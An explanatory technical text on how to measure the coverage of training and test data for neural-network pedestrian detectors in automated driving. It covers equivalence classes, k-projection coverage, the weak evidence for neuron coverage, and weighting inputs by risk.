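Salay and Czarnecki take their method from conventional software testing. ISO 26262 lists equivalence classes and boundary values as ways to choose test cases, and they propose using both for the training and validation data as well. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the software should treat alike, so a few members can represent the rest.

For a pedestrian detector, the team first chooses conditions that could affect detection. It then splits each condition into classes that do not overlap and that together leave nothing out. Ten conditions with four classes each could look like this:

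| Condition | Classes |
|---|---|
| Light | Day; dawn or dusk; night with street lighting; night without |
| Weather | Dry; rain; snow; fog |
| Road | Motorway; country road; city street; car park |
| Glare | None; low sun; headlamps; reflections from the road |
| Distance | Under 10 m; 10–20 m; 20–40 m; over 40 m |
| Occlusion | Fully visible; up to a third hidden; one to two thirds; more |
| Clothing | Light; dark; mixed; reflective |
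| Posture | Upright; bending; seated; lying |
| Body height | Under 1.2 m; 1.2–1.5 m; 1.5–1.8 m; over 1.8 m |
| People nearby | None; 1–3; 4–10; more than 10 |

Classes are useful only if different people would assign the same image to the same class. Agreement is easy for distance, which lidar can measure, and harder for clothing, because a navy coat can look black under a street lamp. Each image also needs ten labels in addition to the box around the pedestrian. Czarnecki and Salay accept this extra work because the labels let a team calculate coverage and see how often labellers disagree.

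In ordinary software, many errors occur at class boundaries, for example when a programmer writes < instead of ≤. A neural network has no line of code for the 20-metre boundary in the table, so images at 19.9 and 20.1 metres are unlikely to reveal errors specific to that boundary. The outer limits of the specification matter more. If the detector must find people up to 40 metres away in at least 2,000 lux, the hardest cases lie near 40 metres and 2,000 lux. A data set that fills the 20–40 metre class with people at 22 metres would miss these cases, so the team can require a fixed share of the images to lie close to the outer limits.

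The last step is to remove impossible combinations, such as low sun at night, because otherwise no data set could reach full coverage. Rare combinations should stay, such as a person lying on a motorway, which may happen after a crash.

### Where the list of conditions comes from

ISO 34503 supplies much of the list for weather, light and roads, but a description of the operating domain includes little about the people in it. Czarnecki and Salay suggest adding features of the concept itself, such as clothing, occlusion and the density of pedestrian traffic. An ontology, which is a structured list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, can provide more features. Barzamini and colleagues built networks of terms that are simple ontologies, and their wheelchair entry gives the team a reason to include "seated" under posture.

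CV-HAZOP, the checklist that Hu and colleagues used to select image changes, generates conditions by combining parameters with guide words. For example, the parameter "light source intensity" and the guide word "more" give overexposed objects. An engineer who works through all the combinations will consider some conditions that nobody would have thought of unprompted, but which conditions come up still depends on the parameters in the checklist.

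A fixed list of conditions cannot easily express relations between objects. Two images can both show a child, a van and a dry city street by day, yet the child may be in front of the van in one and half hidden behind it in the other. A scene graph, as *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) defines it, can record this difference because it has a node for each object and an edge for each spatial relation between two objects. *Towards Traffic Scene Description* (2021) proposes such a graph for comparing traffic scenes from different sources and finding similar ones during validation. A team can find relations that occur often in the graphs, such as "pedestrian behind parked vehicle", and add them to its table.

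### Counting combinations

A data set can contain night images, rain images and images of people lying down without a single image of a person lying on a wet road at night. The team therefore has to count combinations. Ten conditions with four classes each have 4^10 = 1,048,576 full combinations, which fix the class of every condition. There are far fewer combinations of two or three classes:

- Pairs: there are 45 ways to choose two of the ten conditions, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of classes, which makes 720.
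- Triples: there are 120 ways to choose three conditions, and each has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, which makes 7,680.

Excluding low sun on both kinds of night removes two pairs, 64 triples and 131,072 full combinations.

Each image shows one full combination of settings, which includes 45 pairs and 120 triples. Covering all 720 pairs takes at least 16 images, because each image shows only one of the 16 combinations of light and weather. In practice, combinatorial testing software needs about 30 images. The usual reason for stopping at pairs or triples is that failures in conventional software tend to depend on at most three settings, but nobody has established this for neural networks.

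### k-projection coverage

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) turns this count into a score. The team chooses k, the number of conditions to consider together, and states how many images each combination needs. The score is then

cov_k = Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c)

where both sums run over every possible combination c of classes from any k conditions. n(c) is the number of images that show the combination, and w(c) is the number required. Taking the smaller of the two prevents a surplus of sunny images from making up for a lack of foggy ones.

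The following images have three conditions with two classes each. That makes 8 full combinations and 12 pairs, and each pair requires one image.

| Image | Light | Weather | Pedestrian | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day | Dry | Fully visible | day–dry, day–visible, dry–visible |
| B | Day | Rain | Half hidden | day–rain, day–hidden, rain–hidden |
| C | Night | Dry | Half hidden | night–dry, night–hidden, dry–hidden |
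| D | Night | Rain | Fully visible | night–rain, night–visible, rain–visible |

With images A, B and C, the score for k = 1 is 100 per cent, because each of the six classes appears at least once. For k = 2 it is 9/12, or 75 per cent. Adding image D covers the three missing pairs and raises the score to 100 per cent. For k = 3 the four images cover only 4/8 combinations, and one of those missing is a half-hidden pedestrian on a rainy night, probably the hardest of the eight. If every pair required two images, the score for k = 2 would fall to 12/24. The team could bring it back to 100 per cent by photographing the same four combinations again, but the data would still not include a half-hidden pedestrian on a rainy night.

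Cheng and colleagues usually calculate w(c) by multiplying the weights of the individual classes. For example, weights of 3 for night and 2 for rain require six images of rainy nights. A team can use higher weights to require more images where errors would do more harm. The paper's larger example has 20 conditions with three classes each, which form about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. The paper gives 10,260 triples, but the correct number is 30,780, because there are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions and 27 class combinations for each choice.

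The researchers also built a tool that finds the combination that would raise the score most and produces an image of it in a driving simulator. They tried it on six conditions: weather, the curve of the road, the number of lanes, the car's own lane, and the presence of a car ahead and of an oncoming car. The tool added six images to an initial five, and the eleven together covered all 69 possible pairs. A seventieth pair, driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, cannot occur. A simple procedure can find the smallest possible set of new images for k = 1, but the researchers prove that for k = 3 even finding the best single image to add is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

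This lets engineers calculate "adequate coverage", for which Salay and Czarnecki set no threshold. But Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the six new images exposed more errors than six random ones would have. There is little evidence on that question. In a simulation of a simple road vehicle with planted faults, tests selected by a program to cover different situations found only slightly more faults than random tests.

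### How many images does a combination need?

One image shows that a combination is present in the data but gives almost no information about the error rate for that combination. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the probability that a detector gets n independent images right is 0.99^n, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. About 300 independent test images without an error are therefore enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If the detector makes one error, about 473 images are needed.

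To reach that standard in each of the 1,048,576 full combinations, a team would need about 315 million images. A car that recorded one independent image every minute would take about 600 years to collect that many, and longer to encounter the rare combinations often enough. The images must be independent because 300 consecutive video frames of one pedestrian are closer to one sample than to 300.

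Covering every pair takes far fewer images. If the team can choose images freely and all combinations are possible, 16 × 300 = 4,800 images can give every pair 300 images, because each image counts towards 45 pairs. For triples, the number is 64 × 300 = 19,200. However, the 4,800 images can contain at most 4,800 full combinations, which is fewer than one in 200 of those possible.

The saving depends on using results from one combination as evidence about others. The 300 images of people lying on unlit roads differ in weather, clothing and other respects, and the 1 per cent bound applies to that mixture. It applies to people in dark clothing only if clothing makes no further difference. Suppose the detector misses everyone lying on an unlit road in dark clothing. A test set balanced only across pairs may contain no such images, whereas one also balanced across triples would contain 75 among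 the 300, enough to make the failure obvious.

The team can make this assumption explicit with a statistical model. A regression with one term for each class and one for each pair has 436 coefficients and uses them to predict an error rate for all 1,048,576 combinations. It will be wrong wherever three conditions together cause errors that no two of them would. The team can look for such cases by testing a few hundred randomly chosen full combinations and comparing the results with the predictions.

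When each pair is tested separately, some will also pass by chance when they should fail. If the true error rate were exactly 1 per cent in all 720 pairs, about 35 of them would still pass the test of 300 images without an error. A team that wants confidence in all pairs at once needs a stricter test for each.

### Coverage of scene graphs

In scene-graph coverage, two images belong to the same class if their graphs match after the software removes unimportant detail. This method can handle any number of road users, which is awkward to do in a table with fixed columns. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Muehlenstädt and Bause, 2026) also lists this as an advantage of describing traffic with graphs.

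S3C, a framework for camera-based vehicles, applies scene-graph coverage to training data. Its evaluation on 46,006 simulated images measured the share of new failures in testing that fell into graph classes missing from the training data. The goal was a high share with few classes, because if the graphs were so detailed that every image had its own class, all new failures would be in uncovered classes, but so would all the successes. S3C separated failure-causing inputs from others better than existing techniques did. This supports the claim that gaps in scene-graph coverage predict failures, at least in simulation.

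On real roads, software has to derive the graph from the camera image. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* notes that few open-source tools for this are easy to use. Any mistakes such a tool makes carry over into the coverage count. If it misses a half-hidden child, for example, the image is counted as an empty street. Because a scene can contain any number of objects, a team also cannot calculate coverage as a percentage of all possible graphs. It can compare two data sets, or count the images that match a stated pattern such as "pedestrian in the car's lane within 10 metres".

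*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) measures coverage by geometry instead of object names. It combines sensor readings with a calculation of where the vehicle could physically go, and describes the shape of the surroundings within that region. Tests that produce different shapes increase coverage. With two automated vehicles in two simulators, coverage correlated strongly with the number of crashes found. Such a correlation is most informative among test suites of equal size, because larger suites tend to cover more and find more crashes. A vehicle can also crash because of its planner, so the result does not show that tests with higher coverage would also find more missed pedestrians.

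### Coverage in a learned feature space

Engineers can also let a neural network find the ways in which images differ, which requires no list of conditions. Input Domain Coverage, one of the methods that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) survey in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, uses a variational autoencoder. This network compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. Engineers divide the range of each number into intervals and count combinations, much as they would with light and weather. For example, eight numbers with five intervals each give 28 × 25 = 700 pairs of intervals.

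According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) places driving tests on a two-dimensional map and reports that measures of how much of the map the tests cover also correlated strongly with the number of bugs found in simulated driving.

The disadvantage of learned features is that they have no names. An engineer can't send a test driver out to find images whose third feature value lies between 0.8 and 1.4, as they could for fog. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. If those data contained no fog, there may be no interval that corresponds to fog, and foggy images may fall in the same intervals as overcast ones. Learned features are therefore better for finding variety within a known condition than for deciding which conditions to specify.

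### Neuron coverage and the evidence against it

Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of code that their tests run. This is uninformative for a neural network, because almost any image runs all of the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. *DeepXplore* also examined how inputs from different classes activated neurons, and concluded that neuron coverage was a good measure of a test's thoroughness.

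Neuron coverage led to a family of stricter measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes several, including one that divides each neuron's output range into sections and one that uses only the most active neurons in each layer. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that users of neuron coverage implicitly assumed that raising it improves a test suite. Several experiments have since contradicted that assumption.

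*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared coverage with the share of adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail, across 200 test sets. Each set had 1,000 images, so set size could not influence the result. For an elaborate measure called Sign-Sign Coverage, the correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images. Five other structural measures showed no moderate or strong positive correlation either. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted faults instead and also concluded that coverage was a poor indicator of them. One measure it tested, based on how far test inputs differ from the training data, had no significant correlation with faults for any data set or network.

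Deliberately raising coverage did not help either. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term for neuron coverage to a standard method for generating adversarial images, which made the method worse, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The same paper describes how Yan and colleagues retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided generator. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not rise with it. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared whole networks and found either no significant correlation between coverage and robustness or a weak negative one.

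*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier, favourable results. Adversarial images exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space of neuron outputs, while natural images are sparse there. A search designed to find adversarial images will therefore find failures whether or not it raises coverage.

Some newer measures are not stable counts. Kim and colleagues examined Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure based on the variance of neuron outputs. Two images that produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron give a variance of 100. If a tester adds two more images with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, although no image was removed. NLC's inventors had avoided such falls by ignoring any image that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the images. The same four images score 100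 if the first two come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. By contrast, k-projection coverage never falls when an image is added, does not depend on the order of images and has a maximum of 1.

Many of these experiments used classifiers of small images and treated adversarial inputs as the failures, so their results may not apply to a pedestrian detector in rain. They also do not prove that neuron coverage is useless for every purpose. But a team that cites high neuron coverage as evidence of a detector's safety needs to show that coverage predicts failures, and most of the evidence suggests that it does not.

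The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, tested methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative, partly on images of aircraft damage. None of the methods measured either property directly, and none was sufficient alone. The consortium found them helpful for structuring an assessment but thought experts still had to interpret the results.

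### Conditions missing from the list

A coverage score can reach 100 per cent while the data lack an important condition, because the count includes only the conditions on the list. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) gives the example of a network that marks railway tracks in images from the front of a train. The test images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so fog did not count as missing.

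Sahu and Carlan then added synthetic fog to the test images. The network's mean intersection over union, which measures how well the marked areas match the correct ones, fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. In a second case, a classifier missed 3.33 per cent of stop signs in the original images and 32.6 per cent after synthetic snow was added. The coverage score in the railway case was almost perfect, so the researchers had to notice for themselves that fog was missing from the labels.

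One proposed process for collecting adequate test data uses several measures in turn. Engineers select a measure, add data until it reaches its target, and check whether the component performs worse on the new data, which would indicate a weakness. They then repeat these steps with other measures. Under this definition, a test set is adequate when it uncovers defects of every identified safety-critical kind. The original problem remains, because the team still has to think of the kinds of defect.

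The criterion of worse performance also needs care. When Sahu and Carlan tested stop signs with synthetic images that completed the coverage of neuron patterns, the classifier missed 98.33 per cent of them. The classifier may have a serious weakness, or the images may no longer have looked like stop signs. Sahu and Carlan recognise part of this problem, and say that engineers should check whether artificial cases can occur in the ODD and discard unlikely suggestions such as sun with snow and a rainbow.

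*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) approaches missing conditions from the data instead of from a list. Engineers usually define corner cases, meaning rare and difficult situations, by example. Schmidt and colleagues note that one such list treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated cars on sale operate only in traffic jams. In their definition, a new image x with correct label y is a corner case if

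P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish semantic corner cases, in which an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise familiar scene, from covariate ones, in which the whole image differs, for instance because of fog. For a network trained on Cityscapes, which has neither aeroplanes nor bad weather, an aeroplane on the road is a semantic corner case and a foggy street is a covariate one. A child who runs out from behind a parked car is dangerous but need not be a corner case for perception at all, because the training data may contain many such children.

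With this definition, software can look for omissions while the car drives by comparing each new image with the training data in a learned feature space and flagging those that lie far from all of them. Engineers can inspect the flagged images and add missing conditions to the list. This fits the view of Czarnecki and Salay that only extensive testing and data collection in the field can discover situations nobody thought of. The method has two limits. Nearly every new photograph differs from all the earlier ones, so the result depends on the feature space and on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Foggy images also stop counting as corner cases once the training data includes them, even if the detector still performs badly in fog.

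### Differences within a class

Equivalence classes work in ordinary software because the program often processes all members of a class through the same lines of code, but a network may not process them alike. Hu and colleagues found that noise classed as invisible by their formula could change a detector's output, so two images that a labeller would consider identical may produce different outputs. The problem is worse when classes are broad. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes the same difficulty with driving scenarios, since engineers can define them at various levels of detail and each can contain many different situations.

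Sahu and Carlan add that a single image can satisfy the requirement for a combination. This is true if all weights are 1, but a team can prevent it by setting higher weights, as Cheng and colleagues allow. Even then, 300 images of rainy nights from one street may be less informative than 50 from 50 streets, so the team should also require a minimum number of different places, days and people for each combination.

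Test results can show whether a class is too broad. Suppose the detector misses 3 of 150 pedestrians on rainy nights in one city and 18 of 150 in another. The difference is too large to be chance, so something not on the list, perhaps the street lamps or the road surface, affects detection. Once the engineers find the cause, they can add it as a condition. The classes gradually come to match what the network is sensitive to, although a class with few errors so far may still hide differences.

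### Even coverage and real frequencies

A data set that covers all combinations evenly does not resemble ordinary driving, in which dry days are common and people lying in the road are rare. An error rate measured on it can therefore differ from the rate on the road. Suppose the detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at night, and that 10 per cent of the pedestrians a car meets appear at night. The miss rate on the road is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per cent. A test set with equal numbers of day and night images would give 5.5 per cent.

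The distortion can also affect training, because a network learns how common things are as well as what they look like. A network trained on many images of people lying in the road may detect more of them than exist. Developers can counteract this by giving the extra images less weight during training, but the network then learns less from them.

If the team knows the real frequencies, it can correct the test results by weighting each class, as in the calculation above. It can also keep a second test set with natural proportions, using the even set to find weaknesses and the natural one to estimate the overall error rate. Frequencies are easy to estimate for day and night but not for rare combinations. Even in the simple example, if the team knows only that 5 to 15 per cent of pedestrians are met at night, the overall miss rate could be from 1.45 to 2.35 per cent.

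## Which inputs need more data because errors there do more harm?

Coverage counts usually give every missing combination the same weight, but failing to detect a person on an unlit country road tends to do more harm than failing to detect one in a car park at walking pace. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want data sets to represent the more dangerous inputs better, but they don't explain how to rank the inputs. An input risk profile ranks them by weighting each kind of input according to how often it occurs and how much harm an error on it would cause.

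### Exposure, chance of error and severity

For a class of inputs c, such as night scenes, the risk is

risk(c) = e(c) × p(c) × s(c)

where e(c) is the exposure (how often the car meets such inputs), p(c) is the chance that the detector makes an error on one of them, and s(c) is the severity of the harm that follows. ISO 26262 rates hazards in a similar way, by severity, exposure and controllability, which is how easily a driver can still prevent the harm.

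The term "input risk profile" is not well established. Salay and Czarnecki describe the idea without using the name, and *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses "risk profile" for a list of the risks of misreading a traffic sign, which the car updates as it drives. *The missing link* (2021) proposes "risk-aware" safety metrics for perception components. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht et al., 2023) uses "adjusted exposure" for a data set in which developers have changed the share of dangerous cases. Software reliability engineers have long used an "operational profile", which lists how often a program receives each kind of input. An input risk profile also includes how much harm errors on each kind of input could do.

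In the following example, every frame contains one pedestrian, and missing the pedestrian at night counts as four times as harmful as missing one by day.

| | Share of frames | Miss rate | Harm weight | Risk | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.009 | 31% |
| Night | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.020 | 69% |

The average miss rate is only 1.4 per cent because just a tenth of the frames are from night, but night accounts for about 69 per cent of the risk.

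The miss rate is specific to one detector, so these shares change whenever developers retrain it. Abrecht and colleagues leave it out and treat risk as exposure times severity. That product is 0.9 for day and 0.4 for night, which gives night a share of 31 per cent. A team can calculate it before any training, and it shows how much harm each percentage point of error would cause. Multiplying it by the miss rate shows where the present detector's errors do the most harm.

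*The missing link* measures exposure by how often a situation occurs, which suits stopping for a stationary vehicle. ISO 26262 also allows engineers to measure it by share of driving time, which suits following another car at a steady pace. A ranking is meaningful only if it uses the same measure throughout.

### Using the profile for data, targets and training

Suppose developers trained the detector on 90,000 day images and 10,000 night images, and that the miss rate in each class is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of images. If they add 20,000 images in the same proportions, both miss rates and the total risk fall by about 9 per cent. If all 20,000 are night images, the night miss rate falls from 5 to 2.9 per cent and the total risk falls by 29 per cent. Real detectors will not follow the square-root rule exactly, but the same number of new images reduces total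 risk more when they come from the class that contributes most of it.

Some experimental evidence supports training on dangerous cases. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes AdvSim, a method that alters the movements of other vehicles in recorded traffic to make an automated driving system fail. The alterations increased collisions by 376 per cent. After retraining on the original and altered scenes together, collisions fell to 17.7 per cent of cases. The experiment tested a whole driving system, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from perception.

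The profile also affects the error rate that a team should allow. Salay and Czarnecki base the maximum error rate on the safety requirement and its ASIL, but an ASIL is only a letter, so the team still has to choose a number. Two rules seem equally natural in the example:

- A night frame may carry no more risk than a day frame. The night miss rate must then be at most 1 / 4 = 0.25 per cent.
- Night as a whole may carry no more risk than day as a whole. The night miss rate must then be at most 0.009 / (0.1 × 4) = 2.25 per cent.

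The first limit is nine times as strict because it protects each person the car meets at night, however rarely that happens. Verifying it also needs more test data, about 1,200 independent images without an error, compared with about 130 for the other limit.

In training, the profile can enter the loss function, the score that the training algorithm tries to minimise. A weighted loss is

L = Σ w(cᵢ) · ℓ(F(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ w(cᵢ)

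where ℓ measures the error on image xᵢ with label yᵢ, and w(cᵢ) is the weight of the image's class. With weights of 1 and 4, an error on a night image costs four times as much. Salay and Czarnecki count a loss function that represents safety inadequately as a fault in the training procedure. Abrecht and colleagues describe two ways to include severity: weights in the loss, or a larger share of severe cases in the data. A team that does both without adjusting for it counts severity twice. If each night image appears four times and also has a weight of 4, night errors count 16 times as much as they would without either measure. Neither repetition nor weighting adds information, so new night images are worth more than copies of old ones.

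Results from a test set that overrepresents dangerous inputs need to be corrected for how often those inputs occur in normal operation, as results from an evenly balanced set do. Dietterich multiplies each result by P/Q, where P is the probability of the case in normal operation and Q is its probability in the test. In his example of a runway detection system, a search for failures placed 57.2 per cent of its samples in regions where the system failed, compared with 0.6 per cent for random sampling. After the correction, the estimated failure probability was 0.58 per cent, close to the rate from random sampling.

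### Finding the conditions that cause errors

To build a profile, a team first needs to know which conditions make errors likely. The CV-HAZOP checklist can supply many of them through its combinations of parameters and guide words. It adapts hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to computer vision. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues followed information from the light source through a medium, such as air or fog, to the objects in the scene, then to the camera and finally to the algorithm.

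This model has seven parts, because interactions between objects form a separate part and the camera is split into optics and electronics. The parts have 52 parameters, which together with 17 guide words give 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked through each part. The analysis took a year and produced 947 entries, since one combination can have several meanings. The current list has 1,470 entries, according to Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. Three of the original entries, slightly reworded, are:

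| Part and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object: texture | No | The object has no texture | The software cannot match points between two camera images |
| Objects: reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | The software takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera electronics: exposure | Less | The exposure time is shorter than expected | Details disappear in an underexposed image |

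Zendel and colleagues tested whether the listed conditions are difficult for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two camera images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and looked for them in three public data sets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained the most, but only 76. The researchers marked the affected areas and ran six stereo algorithms. Error rates in those areas were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high as in the whole image. Both ends of that range come from KITTI, where the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances often failed in the same difficult areas. The range for the two indoor data sets was 1.15 to 1.97. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the extra errors did not come merely from evaluating small areas.

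The checklist therefore identifies conditions that raise p(c), at least for stereo vision, but it is less useful for the other two factors. Zendel notes that "hazard" in this work mostly means a loss of image quality, and the published sample entries give neither a frequency nor a severity. Zendel and others used the checklist to build WildDash, a set of driving scenes that links test images to the hazards they contain. A team can use it to measure how much a network's performance drops for each hazard.

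Using the list takes judgement. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, found that different analysts could interpret the same general entry very differently. They recommend that a team first write a version of the list for its own task, with an agreed description of what an image must show, and revise it after the first use. Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the 1,470 entries for their work on image changes. They left out entries about the algorithm, the number of cameras and timing, because changing a single image cannot reproduce them.

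### From a missed person to a collision

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are scenario conditions that set off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Low sun is a triggering condition if its glare hides a pedestrian on a crossing, the detector reports nothing and the car doesn't brake. Suppose low sun affects 1 in 50 approaches to an occupied crossing, the detector misses 1 in 10 pedestrians in the glare, and half of these misses last too long for the car to stop. The car then fails to stop in time on 1 in 1,000 approaches to an occupied crossing. The same glare harms nobody on an empty road. Unlike a CV-HAZOP entry, a triggering condition connects a difficult image with its consequences.

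Another approach starts from the harm recorded in accident statistics. If 75 per cent of pedestrian deaths but only 10 per cent of encounters with pedestrians happen at night, for example, deaths per encounter are 27 times as frequent at night as by day. But 27 would be the wrong harm weight, because it already includes the errors of human drivers, who see badly in the dark. A car with lidar may have a very different p(c). Police reports also seldom record what a camera would have seen, such as glare or a partly hidden pedestrian. Accident statistics are most useful for estimating how severe a collision is once it has happened, for example at different impact speeds.

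A third approach looks at individual errors and asks whether they could have affected the car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), where MTBF stands for mean time between failures, counts a perception error as relevant if it reverses the planner's judgement of whether the situation is safe. It takes safe following distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for driving without causing collisions. For a stationary obstacle, a simplified safe distance is

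d_safe = v · t + v² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and b its braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², d_safe is 23 metres. An error that makes a situation look safer than it is matters if

d_real < d_safe < d_reported

If the software places a person who is 22 metres away at 24 metres, the error is relevant because the planner wrongly treats the distance as safe. The same two-metre error at 40 or 15 metres is not relevant, because it does not change whether the planner treats the distance as safe. A missed person counts as infinitely far away, so every miss within 23 metres in the car's path is relevant.

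The paper cites an analysis of motorway driving data in which the probability of a situation where such an error could do harm was about 45 per cent. If errors were equally likely in all situations, more than half would occur where they could do no harm. Counting only the errors that could do harm would then roughly halve an estimate of risk based on all errors. However, the figure describes cars following other cars, and the share for pedestrians in a city could be much higher or lower. It also shows only how often the measure would apply, not how well the measure predicts collisions.

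*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) computes how each perception error in each situation affects the safety of the whole system when a planner acts on the error. To do this, it replaces the perception component with a simple model that produces random errors. Developers can use the resulting risk function to discourage dangerous errors during training and to collect more data for situations where small errors have serious effects. The simple model will not match the real distribution of errors, so the method makes its risk estimate conservative.

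### A risk assessment for network limitations

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start from the weaknesses of neural networks. They combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Their method has six steps:

1. Define the system. In their example, it is a perception module that receives camera images and passes detected objects or a labelled image to the planner.
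2. Describe its functions, how each weakness could impair them, and what an attacker might target.
3. List the hazards that failures could cause and the threats from attackers.
4. Rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and each threat by its impact and how feasible the attack is.
5. Derive an ASIL for each hazard and a risk level for each threat.
6. Set safety goals for the hazards and decide how to treat each threat.

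The example covers five weaknesses: poor generalisation to unfamiliar inputs, high demand for computing power, lack of explainability, physically implausible outputs, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. In the threat analysis, an unfamiliar object that makes the network fail has high impact and medium feasibility, so the risk is high. The proposed treatment includes more varied training data and software that recognises unfamiliar inputs. Late delivery of results to the planner has medium impact and low feasibility, so the team would accept the risk and monitor it. Overall, generalisation and sensitivity to small changes are key concerns.

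Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without using incident data or having several experts check them. Their method also ranks weaknesses of networks, whereas a team building a data set needs a ranking of inputs. For example, "unseen conditions" is a plausible source of danger, but it isn't a specific kind of input that a team can photograph. To get a risk profile of inputs, the team would have to apply the method's steps to each class of input and replace "high" and "medium" with numbers.

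### Severity and exposure are uncertain

The harm from a miss depends on the car's speed, path and planner as well as the image. In the formula above, d_safe falls from 23 to 10 metres when the car slows from 50 to 30 km/h. Missing a person 15 metres ahead is therefore critical at the higher speed but may do no harm at the lower one, although the two images can look the same. A team can account for much of this by including speed and position relative to the car's path in its classes. It must then recalculate the profile whenever the planner changes, because a more cautious planner makes some misses harmless.

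Exposure is hardest to estimate for the rare cases that most need attention. If a test fleet meets three people lying in the road in 100,000 hours, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true frequency is about 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000 hours, so the estimated risk is also uncertain by a factor of 14. But a team often needs only to rank the cases by risk, and the ranking can be more stable than the estimates. In the worked example, if night makes up anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent of frames, its share of the risk ranges from 51 to 78 per cent, so it ranks first throughout. If the ranking changes within the plausible range of exposure, the team can use the upper end of that range for severe cases.

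### Extra weight on rare cases can have a cost

Salay and Czarnecki report no experiment on how better representation of dangerous inputs affects errors on other inputs. A network has limited capacity, so training may remove a few errors at night while adding more by day. Suppose 10 per cent of images are taken at night, and a miss at night does four times as much harm as a miss by day. If extra weight on night images reduces the night miss rate from 5 to 4 per cent but raises the day rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the total risk rises from 0.029 to 0.0295. If the night rate falls to 3 per cent instead, the total risk drops to 0.0255, although the average miss rate rises from 1.4 to 1.65 per cent.

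Developers can reduce this danger by adding night images without removing day images, and by setting a maximum miss rate for each class. They also need to measure the miss rate separately for day and night, since neither the average miss rate nor the total risk shows which class got worse.

### Who chooses the weights?

A harm weight of 4 depends partly on facts, such as whether collisions at night happen at higher speeds. It also depends on value judgements about how to compare a death with an injury, or a missed pedestrian with needless braking that injures a passenger. Engineers make such judgements even without a profile, because an unweighted loss treats every error as equally important.

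People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on what to do. In the worked example, night carries more risk than day for any weight above 1.8, so a team can collect more night images without first settling on a weight of 4. Choosing an acceptable total risk is harder to avoid. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's approach to its first system that drives without constant supervision by the driver. BMW aimed to reduce risks, including those from performance limits and insufficient specifications, to an acceptable level. In Dietterich's example of a lorry on a motorway, the acceptable risk is one death in 100 million hours. Statistical methods can show whether a system meets such a figure, but society has to decide whether the figure is right.

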